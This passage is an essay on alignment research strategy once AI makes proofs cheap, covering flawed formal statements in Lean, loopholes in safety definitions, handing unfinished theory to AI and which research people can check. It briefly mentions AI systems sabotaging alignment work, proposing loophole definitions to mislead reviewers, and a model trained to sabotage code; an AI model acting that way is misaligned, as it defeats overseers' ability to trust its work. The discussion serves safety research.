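Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now generate a decent mathematical result within an hour. If proofs take so little time, definitions and conjectures worth proving something about become the scarce input. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, accordingly wants to credit mathematicians for choosing problems, reformulating them and creating concepts, but not for steps that standard AI tools can reproduce. This scarcity partly predates AI. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, considers one result his second best, although its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right.

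AI may soon suggest good definitions too. Litt assumes AI will surpass people at most or all aspects of mathematics. But people will still have to decide which questions matter to them. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to make that choice themselves instead of waiting to see what happens.

It is easy to write down the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

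for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it.

The mistake therefore comes to light when someone tries to prove the theorem. Attempting a proof also helps reveal mistakes in longer statements. An AI company recently produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of important definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the few that belong to no general family. It considers the system's success in proving the statement the best evidence that the statement was correct.

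A definition of safety can be wrong in a way that makes the theorem easier to prove. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, suppose researchers call a reporter honest if its answers always match what a careful person watching the footage would conclude. An AI might validly prove that a particular reporter meets this definition, but the reporter would still be wrong whenever a thief's photograph fooled that person.

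This failure story immediately shows that the definition is wrong, but it does not provide a better one. ARC described the problem in 2021 and still has no precise definition of the kind of explanation it wants. Conceptual work that did not start from a failure produced a precise definition in logical induction, but none of the properties that follow from that definition shows that it captures something developers need for safety.

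Useful definitions can come from conceptual work or from stories about specific failures, such as cryptographers' stories about eavesdroppers. For safety, failure stories seem to be the better way to test a definition, while conceptual work may suggest definitions that nobody would reach from a single story. Testing definitions against failure stories becomes more important as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because researchers will have many more correct theorems to choose from, and most of them may have nothing to do with safety.

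### Handing unfinished theory to AI

If AI can finish theoretical work quickly, people may have good reason to start projects they could not complete themselves. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even a very incomplete research programme could help people direct future AI researchers and rely less on the AI's own judgment about what to study. He thought this applied particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which might otherwise take decades to become practical.

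Nesov's proposal is more modest than Benya Fallenstein's idea of an AI that would work out how to make itself reliable, because Nesov needs only an AI that can continue a line of research people have started.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody would have to choose to give the AI this work, and that AI companies' AI researchers would probably never take up a research programme that the companies' leaders did not respect. John Wentworth thought outsiders could do the work with models sold to the public. Others answered that companies might keep their best models or most of their computing power for their own use. The main mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from AI companies, which fits Jurkovic's concern, but outsiders might still have been able to obtain similar results.

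A commenter called Charbel-Raphaël objected that short deadlines made long-term research less useful, by a factor he estimated at about ten, because the same people could work on existing systems or on policy. He also doubted that agent foundations was heading in the right direction, and warned that giving AI researchers a mistaken theory could entrench the mistake. Nesov's argument shows that unfinished theory can keep some of its value, but not that it is worth more than the alternatives.

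Manheim defended mathematical safety research, but when a reader asked whether language models could speed it up, he answered that he expected them to help at least as much with making AI more capable, and that this would be a net loss. As the last row of the table of deadlines shows, theory can catch up only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up AI development.

### Which research people can check

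AI can safely take over research only if people can tell good work from bad. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of judging research. Sometimes people can measure progress with a number, such as how often a model cheats. In ordinary science, they can test predictions by experiment or check the mathematics. For what he calls conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never see the answer. Philosophers and political thinkers working this way have often disagreed for a long time.

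Carlsmith is therefore most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, even when the AI doing it might sabotage the work. Lean proofs are a good example, because people can check them without trusting the author. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how several independent programs checked an inert copy of Alpöge's proof, so no malicious code in the original could interfere. Two of the programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

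The first of the communities' four criteria was that the statement itself be correct, and they relied on experts in Lean and number theory to judge this. Xena found that, for about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems from October that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that a computer had checked the code could easily have been misled.

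A theorem about AI safety would need further checks:

| What people need to know | How they can find out |
|---|---|
| Is every step of the proof valid? | Independent programs check it |
| Does the formal statement say what the researchers meant? | Experts read the definitions |
| Does the definition of safety leave out a danger? | People look for failures that it would allow |
| Do the assumptions hold for a real system? | Researchers run experiments, if the system exists |
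| Would the result reduce the risk? | People weigh arguments about how developers would use it |

Making proofs easier to produce helps most with the first of these. An AI trying to mislead people would be very unlikely to get a false proof past the checkers, but it might propose a definition with a loophole that nobody notices.

Carlsmith's distinction favours neither side of the dispute over relevance. He counts theories of agency as conceptual research, but also accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and criticism of proposals that nobody can test yet. Most of Christiano's failure stories are conceptual research by this standard. Naming a failure mode makes research easier to check only when someone can produce the failure in a real system, as Anthropic's researchers did when they trained a model that went on to sabotage their code. People can only argue about a story of a future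 system, though the story does give them a particular danger to look for in a definition.

A theory can also stop being conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense if it becomes testable. He points out that Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance but would not count because it made testable predictions. Dewey's suggestion of using HRAD to look for weaknesses in existing AI systems would make a theory of reasoning testable in the same way, without requiring the theory to begin from a failure.

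He suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve how people judge everything else. For example, AI researchers could run many experiments on whether debates between AI systems help people reach correct conclusions. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. For superintelligence, he expects such advances to be necessary, though people might have help making them.

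This is a reason to put testable work first while keeping some conceptual research going, but it does not remove the deadline. Carlsmith thinks that rushing through automated alignment research while AI was rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would still be extremely valuable.
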